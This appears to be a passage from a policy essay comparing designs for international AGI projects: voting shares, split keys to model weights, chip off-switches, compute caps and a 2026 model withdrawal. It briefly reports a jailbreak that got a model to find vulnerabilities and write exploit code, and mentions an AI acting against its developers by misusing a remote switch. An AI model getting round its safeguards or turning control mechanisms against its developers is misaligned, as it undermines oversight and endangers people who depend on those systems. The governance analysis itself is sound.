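The founders would pay in proportion to their shares. MacAskill expects that on current trends the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Belfield estimated in 2024 that a training run in about 2030 would cost $10 billion to $100 billion, and the data centre roughly ten times as much. If the project cost $1 trillion, the American share would be $520 billion, or about $578 billion if the paying shareholders also had to cover the tenth of the shares set aside for states in good standing.

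### Who could pass or block a decision

Votes depend on equity in the project. The United States would hold 52 per cent and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. States in good standing would divide another 10 per cent, half of it equally and half by population. The last 23 per cent would be sold in stages to other states, companies and individuals.

Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could pass or block any of them alone, even if every other shareholder voted the other way.

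Major decisions need two thirds of the votes. They include the choice of company, limits on the goals that developers give an AI, when to deploy a model or release its weights, enforcement, and amendments to the treaty. The United States could block any of these but would need another 14.7% of the votes to pass one. Even if other states bought every share on sale, the nine founders would together have 67% of the votes, a third of a percentage point more than they need to pass a decision on their own. If one ally with an average holding refused, the other founders would need outside votes.

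The eight allies could not block a major decision with their 15 points. In his summary, MacAskill protects them by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree. Any four allies could then stop a major decision. The voting clause in the draft treaty omits this rule and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the United States could outvote all eight founding allies by winning over enough of the newer shareholders.

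Companies can complicate this further. They may buy shares and collect profits, but they have no votes, so every share they buy shrinks the total number of votes and increases the American portion of it. If *n* is the percentage of equity without votes, then:

US share of votes = 52 ÷ (100 − *n*)

The result reaches two thirds when *n* is 22. The share reserved for states in good standing could have the same effect. The summary includes that share in the distribution of votes, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a members-only benefit.

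| Which equity carries votes | Total voting points | US share of votes | Points the US needs from others for a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 100 | 52.0% | 14.7 |
| All except the share reserved for states in good standing | 90 | 57.8% | 8.0 |
| All, but companies own half the equity on sale | 88.5 | 58.8% | 7.0 |
| All, but companies own everything on sale | 77 | 67.5% | None |
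| Founders' equity only | 67 | 77.6% | None |

In the last two cases the United States could pass any major decision alone, including an amendment to the treaty. It could also do so on the first day if unsold shares carried no votes. Restoring the six-founder rule to the treaty would solve most of the problem.

The United States would keep its veto over enforcement. The draft doesn't bar members from voting on their own cases, so if the United States broke the treaty, it could block the response. Baruch wanted to rule out this kind of veto in 1946, and this design would give one to the state with the most power to break the agreement.

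### Joining by degrees

Two other designs would have states commit themselves gradually. Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies. It would have five phases:

1. The partners agree on a pilot and order the next generation of AI chips in advance.
2. They build a data centre with those chips and train a frontier model.
3. If the pilot succeeds, they repeat it with each new generation of chips, about every one to two years.
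4. They bring in the remaining private and national frontier projects.
5. They negotiate agreements with adversaries, who can monitor the partnership but not join it.

Chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, for a set period. The partnership would use the chips to train its models and then pass the chips on to licensed organisations. No law would ban training elsewhere, and companies outside the partnership could still build smaller models. This method needs no inspector to decide whether a training run is legal, but it only works while the partners control the supply of the best chips.

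The proposed model is the programme to build the F-35 fighter, in which American allies share the costs and the United States leads. Belfield acknowledges that the programme is notorious for delays and rising costs. The partnership's data centres would be in the United States, and the US government would make the decisions after consulting its allies. They could object or leave, but would probably have no votes.

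In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, describes a "CERN for AI", a project named after the European physics laboratory that would build AI for civilian use. Companies and countries would first develop highly secure chips and data centres together, then do joint safety research and agree on a plan. After that, they would pool their resources to build AI well beyond human ability, and finally distribute weaker versions around the world. He puts security first because a joint project that advanced quickly without it would probably have its work stolen.

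He would start the pooling with very small steps. One company might commit 1 per cent of its computing power, a second would match it, the first would go up to 3 per cent, and so on. Members could also sign pledges that take effect only when enough others have signed. Nobody would have to take a large risk at any one moment, which is what the two sides in 1946 failed to arrange. But a company that has committed 3 per cent still has 97 per cent for its own work and can easily leave, so its country gives up very little until the pooling is nearly complete.

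Another note in Forethought's series on international AGI projects takes nearly the opposite approach. When AI crossed certain capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. The leading state would act first, but only temporarily. A month is also very little time to write a treaty, given that the Intelsat agreements took two years.

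| Design | Members | Training outside the project | Who decides | What a leading state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Any state | Banned above 10²⁴ FLOP | Not specified | Its right to train anything near the frontier |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | Nine founders, then any state that buys equity | Permission needed above 10²⁷ FLOP | Shareholding states, with 52% for the US | Some control over major decisions, and frontier training on its own |
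| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The US and allied democracies | Legal, but without the best chips | The US, after consulting allies | Secrecy about its training runs and some of the benefits |
| CERN for AI (Brundage) | The US and allies at first, eventually all states | Possibly legal at first | Mostly not specified | A rising share of its companies' computing power |

### What CERN and Intelsat replaced

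CERN shows that governments can share expensive equipment for a long time. By the 1950s particle accelerators cost more than a small European country could afford, so the members pooled their money. Training costs are now pushing AI in the same direction. But Belfield thinks the comparison is weak because CERN's work is mainly scientific and has little military use, so even rival states can cooperate on it safely.

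CERN also never replaced national weapons work. France helped found the laboratory in 1954 and, while a member, tested its first atomic bomb in 1960. A CERN for AI would have to take over work that governments regard as important to their security, and CERN's history gives little evidence about whether they would allow that.

Intelsat is a closer match because satellites had commercial and strategic value. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build a network alone, but chose an international one without any serious pressure from its allies. It wanted to compete with the Soviet Union for influence in developing countries and to prevent the telephone company AT&T from building a private monopoly that served mainly rich countries.

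The first agreements, signed in 1964, gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. For important decisions it needed a further 12.5 points from other members. For some of these, such as budgets and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them for ever. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

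Intelsat's voting rule was better for allies than a simple two-thirds majority would have been. It required a fixed number of votes beyond the American ones, so the United States could never pass a decision alone. The new AGI design could copy this rule.

The United States did lose its dominance. New agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its votes at 40 per cent and took management of the system away from the American company that had run it. This is good evidence that a leading state can accept a shrinking role in a project it started. But everyone had expected the American technological lead to shrink, and the Europeans had accepted poor terms in 1964 in return for a promise to renegotiate. MacAskill's draft treaty contains a similar promise, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI widened the American lead, the United States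 would have less reason to offer better terms in that renegotiation.

Intelsat did not require any state to disarm. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems, and American export rules made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from them. In 1971 the Soviet Union launched a rival network, Intersputnik, which remained small. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after competition had grown and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the American motive for supporting it.

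### Does a bloc project disarm its leader?

An international project that included only the United States and its allies would probably strengthen the United States against everyone else. MacAskill says his plan would let the country "entrench its dominance in AI". The United States would share the costs with allies, hire their best researchers and get priority access to advanced chips, and the other members might agree not to supply its rivals. Belfield likewise expects the allied partnership to have a clear lead over any alternative. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that a group of governments would have more hard power than one state and could include the whole chip supply chain.

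The leading country would become somewhat weaker relative to its allies. It would have to consult them, share profits and, under the Intelsat design, win their votes for major decisions if the six-founder rule survived. This would help if the main fear is that one government, or one leader, will gain complete control of very powerful AI. It would do much less for states outside the bloc, which would face a larger and better-funded programme than before.

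The United States could also rebuild its national programme quickly. Under the Intelsat design, half of the project's chips would be on US territory, and the contractors would probably be American companies that still had their staff and older models. MacAskill would guard against a takeover with remote switches to disable the data centres and by dividing the encrypted weights among the founders. If those safeguards failed, rebuilding could take almost no time. MAGIC would remove more of this capacity because its site and staff would be in a neutral country, but the leading states would still have large numbers of chips for ordinary business.

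Outsiders might find a joint project easier to check than a national one. Belfield points out that the partners would have to tell one another when a large training run was due, how long it would take and how much compute it would use. They could pass some of this information to a rival, along with edited results of safety tests. A surprise attack would also be harder to prepare if several governments had to know about it. But rivals would still need some way to find a secret programme elsewhere, and they would have to trust information that the partners had chosen to release.

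Larger training runs might also make the danger arrive sooner. MacAskill accepts that his project would speed up AI development in exchange for more control over when to stop and start it. Brundage also expects faster progress once members pool their capabilities. The nuclear equivalent would be putting the arsenals under shared command and then enlarging them. The project could still be safer than a race, but only if it used its lead to slow down at the right time.

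### A partnership without the leaders

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a project for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI resources but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. Neither the United States nor China would need to join.

By one estimate, the United States controls about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 per cent and the European Union 5 per cent. Other countries can either depend on foreign models, which the provider could restrict or withdraw, or use fewer of them and fall behind. A partnership would let them train their own models together by sharing computing power, data and costs. Members could contribute partly in kind, and their licensing rights might depend on how much they had contributed.

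Its members would start far behind. A chart in the blueprint puts the computing power of the G7 countries other than the United States at the equivalent of 79,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. The United States has the equivalent of 1,079,000, nearly fourteen times as many. Abecassis and colleagues reply that five planned European data centres should each have more than 100,000 specialised chips by 2027, and that clever methods can make up for some of the gap. They also hope to attract researchers home. Of the field's 100 most cited researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

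The plan would not require the leading states to give up anything. They might lose some researchers, but they would keep their models, chips and companies, and one more organisation would be trying to reach the frontier. That could be an improvement for the bridge powers, but it would not be disarmament. Similarly, a new nuclear-armed state would reduce its allies' dependence without reducing anyone else's arsenal.

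The partnership could also be a source of bargaining power. MacAskill wants democratic countries to form a coalition before they approach the United States, and suggests they could threaten to build their own AGI or to withhold chips and chipmaking machines. Abecassis and colleagues admit that their plan relies on continued access to hardware, much of it sold by American companies, so the threat would be rather weak at first.

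### Bureaucracy, power and China

Many people first object that an international project would be slow and badly run. Belfield agrees that it would be more bureaucratic than a market, and Hausenloy and colleagues accept that centralizing safety research could slow it down by reducing the variety of approaches. Brundage would limit the damage by leaving private companies the jobs they do better, such as chip design. He also wants the project's founders to plan in advance how to close it if it fails. That is sensible, but if it closed, its members would have to decide who got the model weights.

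The risk of concentrated power is more serious. A single project could make it easier for a government or a small group to control the most powerful technology in the world, which is one of MacAskill's main doubts about his own proposal. Belfield replies that rising costs have already left only four or five companies able to work at the frontier, so a joint project might reduce the number from four to one. But the last step matters more than the earlier ones because it removes the last competitors. He therefore wants strong oversight by the US Congress and courts.

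Brundage distinguishes where a capability is located from who decides how to use it. Governments could keep AI development in one organisation while giving the public and many states a say in its rules, and some decisions could go to randomly chosen people with no stake in the outcome. MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become authoritarian than a single democracy, because each member would demand protection from the rest. His reasoning is plausible, but a small change to the voting clause in his draft could remove that protection.

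Preventing theft also conflicts with preventing abuse. MAGIC would divide its scientists into groups with limited knowledge of each other's work. This would make it harder for a spy to steal everything, but also harder for an honest employee to notice the leadership misusing a model. Brundage would like to test such separation but worries that too much would destroy outside trust. He wants clear public information about who can change the AI's goals and strong protection for whistleblowers.

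China is the hardest case for membership. Belfield considers a joint US-China project "neither feasible nor desirable" because of the risk of espionage and theft. His partnership would also continue to deny China the best chips. He acknowledges that China could feel threatened, but hopes that monitoring and shared information would reassure it. Brundage is more open to Chinese membership and thinks the question should be addressed soon, because China is strong in AI and Taiwan is central to chip production. He sees a serious possibility that both countries would take part if early security work were successful and transparent.

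MacAskill's offer to China is less attractive than it first appears. Even if China bought all 23 per cent of the equity on sale and somehow received the whole 10 per cent reserved for states in good standing, it would hold 33 per cent, which is not enough to block a major decision. It would have to stop training its own frontier models in exchange for profits, access and a minority vote in a project that the United States could nearly always control. MacAskill recognises that a UN-led project would be fairer to China and more legitimate, but he thinks it is less feasible and could get stuck in the Security Council.

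If China refused to join, the United States and its allies would have merged their programmes while China kept its own. Each side could then cite the other as a reason to continue development.

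## Keeping the host country or a member from taking the project over

A joint project disarms its members only while none of them can take it over. A government could do that by seizing the data centres on its territory, copying the model weights or recruiting the staff. The strongest member is the most obvious risk. MacAskill's design for Forethought spreads out the data centres, divides the weights and includes shutdown switches that every founding government could use, mainly to stop the United States from taking full control once the project has built AGI. His summary includes all three safeguards, but his draft treaty includes only the spread of data centres.

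### Where to put the data centres

Belfield proposes that American security agencies guard the allied partnership's data centres, which would all be on US soil. That may be the best protection against foreign spies, but it would not protect the project from a takeover by the United States.

Under MacAskill's even split of computing power between the United States and the other founders, if the United States seized its half, it could still do the same training runs, but each would take about twice as long. Up to eight countries would share the other half, so probably none of them could match the United States alone. The project would also probably train each model in one place, because large training runs depend on very fast connections between chips, and the country with the most chips would be the natural choice.

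Hausenloy and colleagues prefer a neutral host, which would have no frontier companies of its own to take over the work. However, a small state might find it hard to resist pressure from a large one.

Nuclear planners have faced the same choice since the 1970s. A study of shared regional fuel plants in 1975–77 found them technically sound but warned that the host might obstruct them. In *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), an expert group set up by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) considered three kinds of site: a country that already had the technology, a country that did not, and a place whose special legal status limited the host's jurisdiction. The group associated countries without the technology with the danger that the host would use the plant to make weapons or as cover for a secret programme.

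That reasoning favours hosts that already know how to enrich uranium, because the aim is to stop the technology from spreading. Disarming the leaders in AI has a different aim, and the same rule would put the project in the countries that are supposed to be giving up the capability. Special legal status would make a seizure clearly illegal but would not physically prevent one. The 1946 plan relied instead on similar plants in other countries, which works less well if one host has half of everything.

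### Splitting the key to the weights

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key, a fairly short string of digits, can read it. If one government held the key to the weights, it would control the model. MacAskill suggests dividing the key among several holders with a method called Shamir's secret sharing. A fixed number of holders, the threshold, can recover the key together, and any smaller group learns nothing about it.

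The simplest version uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5 and two holders out of three must agree. Someone chooses a slope at random, say 3, which gives the line

f(x) = 5 + 3x

The secret is the value of the line at x = 0, which nobody receives. The three holders get the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can work backwards:

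- 8 and 11: the line rises by 3 in one step, so at x = 0 it is 8 − 3 = 5.
- 8 and 14: the line rises by 6 in two steps, or 3 a step, so at x = 0 it is again 8 − 3 = 5.
- 11 and 14: the line rises by 3 in one step, and two steps back from 11 is 11 − 6 = 5.

Someone who holds only the share 8 knows one point on the line but not its slope. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 8, and if it were 7, the slope would be 1. Every possible secret fits some line through that point, so the share doesn't help the holder guess the secret. To make this exact, real systems keep only the remainder after dividing by a prime number. With the prime 17, the shares in this example are still 8, 11 and 14, and each of the 17 possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Real systems use far larger primes.

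A higher threshold needs a curve with more random numbers in it. MacAskill would require two thirds of the nine founders, which is six, to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights. If *s* is the key and the five *a*'s are random, the formula is:

f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

Each founder would hold the value at a different x. Any six founders could recover the key, but five could not. If three founders lost or destroyed their shares, the other six could still open the file. If a fourth did so, nobody could open it again unless another copy of the key existed.

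This would give the United States one share in nine, although it would have 52 per cent of the votes. It could not open the weights even with four allies, while six of its eight allies could open them without it. Washington would probably object to that. A second layer of encryption with an American key would meet the objection, but would let the United States lock everyone else out. The split would also let any four founders block the use of stored weights in practice, even if they had lost the vote.

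The split key protects stored weights well. A thief who copied the encrypted file, or a host that seized the building where it was stored, would have nothing usable. But the protection has gaps:

- The company that trains a model has the weights before anyone encrypts them, so the other members have to trust that it kept no copy.
- A computer must decrypt the weights to run the model, and a model that serves customers runs all the time. Anyone who obtains a readable copy no longer needs the key.
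- Staff who go home take what they have learned with them.

A project could limit the risk to weights in use by keeping them in a few closely guarded data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests this, and adds that another party must be able to confirm that the security would stop insiders too. Security good enough to stop the most capable states could take many years to build. Belfield wrote in 2025 that no AI company had reached even the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The third level is roughly what it takes to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees.

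### Switching off the chips

A host that seized the buildings would still have the chips, even if it could not read the stored weights, and could use them to train a new model. A shutdown switch is meant to prevent this. An ordinary remote switch would not be enough, because the host could disconnect the building and the signal would never arrive. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes chips that stop unless they keep receiving permission:

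1. A small circuit in the chip produces a random number and sends it out.
2. Whoever holds the signing key returns a licence that is valid only for that number.
3. The circuit checks the signature and adds to the chip's allowance of operations.
4. The allowance falls as the chip works, and the chip stops when it reaches zero.

Each chip would contain thousands of these circuits, each controlling a small but essential part of the chip's work. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5 per cent of the area of a large AI chip. Several parties could share control of the signing key. If the rule were again six founders out of nine, any four could stop the chips by refusing to sign. The chips might keep running for days after a refusal, because licences might be made to last that long so that network failures wouldn't stop the chips.

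Petrie's paper describes a design that chips already in data centres would not have. He mainly considers a private group with about $1 billion that tries to unlock chips in secret. He treats a state with open access to the chips as a harder case, because it may have skilled engineers, secret knowledge of weaknesses and a role in making the chips. A host government that had seized a data centre would be that harder case, with plenty of time and no need to hide. The switch would therefore probably delay such a government, but nobody can yet estimate for how long.

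Allies would also have to trust the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that remote shutdown concentrates control in the few states that produce chips, currently led by the United States. The country that remote shutdown was supposed to restrain would have the most influence over how it worked. Petrie suggests auditing the designs and taking apart a sample of finished chips to look for hidden changes.

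*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares shared control of large AI training runs to permissive action links, locks on nuclear weapons that need more than one authorised person to open. It describes such control of training runs as speculative and perhaps justified only in extreme situations. Attackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, might use a remote switch to disable computers that people depend on, and everyone with a veto would gain a great deal of power.

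MacAskill does not say how many founders it would take to use his switches. If one were enough, any founder could threaten to stop the project over an unrelated trade dispute, but if all nine had to agree, the host could block a shutdown. He suspects that the United States would reject the switches, and offers a milder version in which each founder would own a fixed fraction of the chips and could destroy its own. If the founders divided the chips in proportion to their equity, the eight allies would together own about 22 per cent. Even if the allies destroyed all their chips, the United States would keep more than three quarters of the project's computing power.

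Engineers have considered similar devices for nuclear plants. *Proliferation resistance design of a plutonium cycle*, a study by the Battelle laboratories in Washington State, concluded that making a shared plant unusable could give other countries time to respond if the host took it over. It estimated that its recommended design features would add less than 2 per cent to the cost. Lewis (2006), in *Forden and Thomson in JIR*, describes a proposal to supply Iran with advanced centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, which would wreck themselves if anyone stopped them to adapt the plant for weapons-grade uranium. According to the proposal, Iran would then need many years of development to use the machines. A delay of a few weeks in AI would be less useful unless the other governments had already agreed what to do with it.

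### The lessons of Urenco and Eurodif

Two European companies show what can go wrong when countries share a sensitive technology. Urenco, a uranium enrichment company formed by the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands, originally shared the technology with all its partners. According to the IAEA group, Eurodif, which enriched uranium in France, gave its partners a financial share in the plant and its output but did not let them see the technology or help run the plant.

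Urenco's technology leaked in the 1970s, when the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from work linked to the company. Pakistan based its first two centrifuges on early Urenco designs, according to Physics Today's *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. A briefing in NonPro Archive's *Pages 55-56 from FCO 151_47* (2023) says Pakistan's secret enrichment plant prompted multilateral talks on controlling centrifuge exports. Khan later ran a black market in nuclear technology, which probably also supplied Iran in the 1990s, according to Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program*.

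Pakistan was never a partner in Urenco. The three governments could keep all their promises to one another and still lose the technology through one person with access. The IAEA group says the risk of leaks grows as more participants gain access. Khan's case is consistent with this, but it does not show that a national company would have been safer, since spies also took secrets from the American bomb project.

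A leak from an AI project could be much worse. Pakistan had the designs but still had to build the machines and a plant, which gave other governments time to notice and try to stop it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that nuclear designs alone are often not enough to build a weapon, whereas stolen weights would let someone with moderate expertise skip the huge cost of training.

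Eurodif lost the trust of one partner, Iran, which took a stake in the 1970s under the Shah. Relations with France broke down after the 1979 revolution, and Iran never got the fuel. France was not solely responsible, because the new Iranian government had cancelled much of the Shah's nuclear programme. Still, Iran had paid for part of a plant that it could neither run nor reach. The IAEA group lists bad experiences with foreign suppliers among the reasons a country might want its own enrichment plant. It also cites Eurodif as an example of a joint facility based on national law alone, and notes that a state can change its own law if no binding international agreement prevents it.

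Most members of MacAskill's project would be in a position like Iran's, with a financial stake but no part of the key. A founder would be better off because it could help keep the stored weights locked, but it could not use its share of the key to get the model for itself.

Thomson and Forden (2006), in *Iran as a Pioneer Case for Multilateral Nuclear Arrangements*, tried to combine the advantages of both companies. Iran and Western governments would jointly own an enrichment plant on Iranian soil, with Western technicians there at all hours and Western managers involved in every operating decision. Iran would promise not to enrich uranium anywhere else, as Urenco's partners had done. Arms Control Wonk (2006) describes a version in which a company owned by the governments would lease Iran's enrichment facilities. In reply to objections, Thomson argued that on-site foreign staff and sealed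 machines that were hard to copy would make it harder for Iran to seize the plant or use it to hide secret work. The same arrangement in an American data centre would put foreign engineers in a good position to notice the first signs of a takeover.

### How many countries to let in

More members would mean more people who might steal or leak the project's work. A reader of Forethought's paper on Intelsat commented that stopping the technology from spreading in a multilateral project would be "hard, if not impossible", and that this alone might make the project a bad idea. Forethought replied that the project could limit membership, require strong security from members and contractors, and share only some of its technical information. It also argued that countries inside the project would have less reason to build frontier AI themselves and perhaps publish the weights. A country kept out for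 security reasons might start its own frontier AI programme, which the project was meant to prevent.

Hausenloy and colleagues agree that inclusion and security can conflict. They would let many countries take part in the ban on outside training but few in the most advanced research. They cite the American bomb project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that large projects can keep secrets. But it had a serious leak. Belfield describes Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee with British citizenship, as perhaps its most important Soviet spy. Several of the other spies were Americans, so excluding foreigners would not have stopped the spying.

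Strict security would also weaken the protection against a takeover by the host. Belfield notes that many government sites require staff to be citizens. If an American site applied this rule, it would exclude the foreign staff who might notice the United States preparing to take over the project. The IAEA group thought that a multinational team lowers the risk of anyone diverting nuclear material, unless its members collude. Foreign engineers on an AI project might leak its secrets, but they would also be a check on the host.

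The best compromise is probably to share control widely but restrict knowledge of the research. Many governments could hold shares of the key and the right to refuse licences, while a small vetted group did the research and foreign observers watched the buildings without seeing the code. Governments would still need some details of a training run to decide whether to allow it, and those details may be sensitive.

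MacAskill's design would only partly guard against a takeover. China would join as a later investor, not a founder, so it would have neither a share of the key nor access to a shutdown switch.

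## Rolling national AI back to a lower capability

A leading state could also reduce its own AI capability without handing anything to a joint project. There are three ways to do it:

- capping new training below the size that companies have already reached
- withdrawing models that people already use
- decommissioning chips, by switching them off permanently or destroying them

Some proposed caps on AI training are too high to count as a rollback. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute behind AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware. Four of them limit training, and two of those set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, the same as in MacAskill's design. Training Grok 4 again would use only about half of that. The other two limits, 10²⁵ and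 10²⁴ FLOP, would be rollbacks.

### The MIRI draft agreement

The lowest of these limits comes with a fifteen-article draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, want to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They believe nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe, and that a halt might have to last for decades. The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, each with a veto, and a technical body would run inspections. Other states would join later.

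The rules on training depend on how much compute a run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Without the last rule, a company could take a model it had trained with 10²⁶ FLOP before the treaty and keep improving it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, many with weights that anyone can download. Governments can't stop people from running those models, but they could stop large-scale changes to them.

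The cap is 1/500 of the compute used for Grok 4. It would also rule out the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement reports that companies had trained about 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with GPT-4. The MAGIC proposal sets the same cap, but MAGIC itself would train more advanced models, whereas under the MIRI draft nobody would.

To enforce the cap, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any group of chips with more computing speed than 16 Nvidia H100s (16 "H100-equivalents") would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are roughly what a well-funded university laboratory has. Each state would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location and the type, number and serial numbers of their chips. It would then update the register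 at least every 90 days. Companies would keep ownership of their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are.

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered cluster could therefore train small models easily, but would need a long time to break the cap.

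The agreement would let existing models keep running, so it would lower the capability of new models but only freeze the capability of those in use. For several years, the old models would probably be better than any that companies could lawfully train.

### How better methods erode the cap

Algorithmic progress makes a fixed cap on compute weaker every year. Suppose that a model took C FLOP to train, that the legal limit is L, and that the compute needed falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, a company can train an equally capable model with

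C ÷ rᵗ

This reaches the legal limit when rᵗ = C ÷ L. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

t = ln(C ÷ L) ÷ ln(r)

For Grok 4 and the MIRI cap, C ÷ L is 500. The historical value of r is about 3, according to a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that Scher and colleagues rely on. At that rate, a legal training run could match Grok 4 after about 5.7 years (ln(500) ÷ ln(3)).

Progress could be faster than that, so the table compares the historical rate with two assumed rates, six-fold and 60-fold. The last column shows what would happen if governments kept lowering the cap to hold capability constant.

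| Yearly fall in compute needed | Speed compared with the historical trend | Years until a legal run matches Grok 4 | Years until a falling cap reaches 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.6 times | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| 60-fold | 3.7 times | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Because the gains multiply, a 60-fold improvement would only require research to move 3.7 times as fast as before. AI systems that do much of the research might make that possible. Progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. Another invention of that size would bring the date in the first row forward by nearly two years.

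The calculation assumes a constant rate and treats better methods as a perfect substitute for compute, which they may not be. If the frontier model had used ten times as much compute as Grok 4, matching it with a legal run would take another 2.1 years at the historical rate, but only about seven more months at the 60-fold rate.

Matching Grok 4 would not be dangerous in itself, since the agreement would let people keep using Grok 4. The danger would come later, when companies could legally train models better than any that existed when the agreement began.

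Lowering the cap would help only for a while. The head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately, but a change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. At the historical rate, the cap would have to fall to 10²² FLOP within about four years, and 16 unregistered chips can do that much training in a week. Governments would then have to monitor ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

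### Why the draft also limits research

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and that they propose it only because the cap would fail without it. Their draft covers four kinds of work:

- training methods that greatly raise the capability of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- ways to spread training across many sites, outside monitored facilities
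- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Chip design is on the list because a secret data centre with more efficient chips would use less electricity and be easier to hide. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, climate modelling or self-driving cars, would remain legal. The technical body would ban some of the restricted work and allow the rest under monitoring.

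Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. The number of people involved may be manageable, since Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, although about 70,000 people attend the top conferences. The list of approved methods provides another check, because an unfamiliar method in a monitored training run would be evidence of illegal research.

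The ban would be weakest against small groups. A few people working on a completely different approach to AI with ordinary computers might escape notice, as the draft's supporters admit. But an imperfect ban could still be very useful. If it reduced the yearly improvement from three-fold to 1.5-fold, it would take about 15 years, instead of 5.7, before a legal run could match Grok 4. Nobody seems to know whether a ban could do that. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work.

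### Withdrawing a model: Claude Fable 5

Scher and colleagues decided to leave existing models alone because, in August 2025, those models did not seem clearly able to help much in creating superintelligence. They accept that governments would have to control the use of a dangerous model too if companies had already trained one. By June 2026 that had become a practical question, at least for cyberattacks. Anthropic described its Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

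Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from both models, whether inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported a US official's confirmation that the order came from the Commerce Department.

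The order did not apply to Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available, so its customers in effect went back to the previous generation.

The government was worried about a jailbreak, a technique for getting around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that this was minor because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same code. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and it was complaining at the time that the government had recalled a model over a narrow flaw and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases across the industry.

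The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again on 1 July. By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, though with more false alarms during ordinary coding. It also promised the government earlier access to future models for testing. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had confirmed the change and described two weeks of work to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests.

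The case shows that a government can force a company to withdraw a leading model within hours, without an inspector or a treaty. But the withdrawal lasted less than three weeks, and service resumed the day after the controls ended. Anthropic presumably still had the weights and enough chips to run them, so it had nothing to rebuild.

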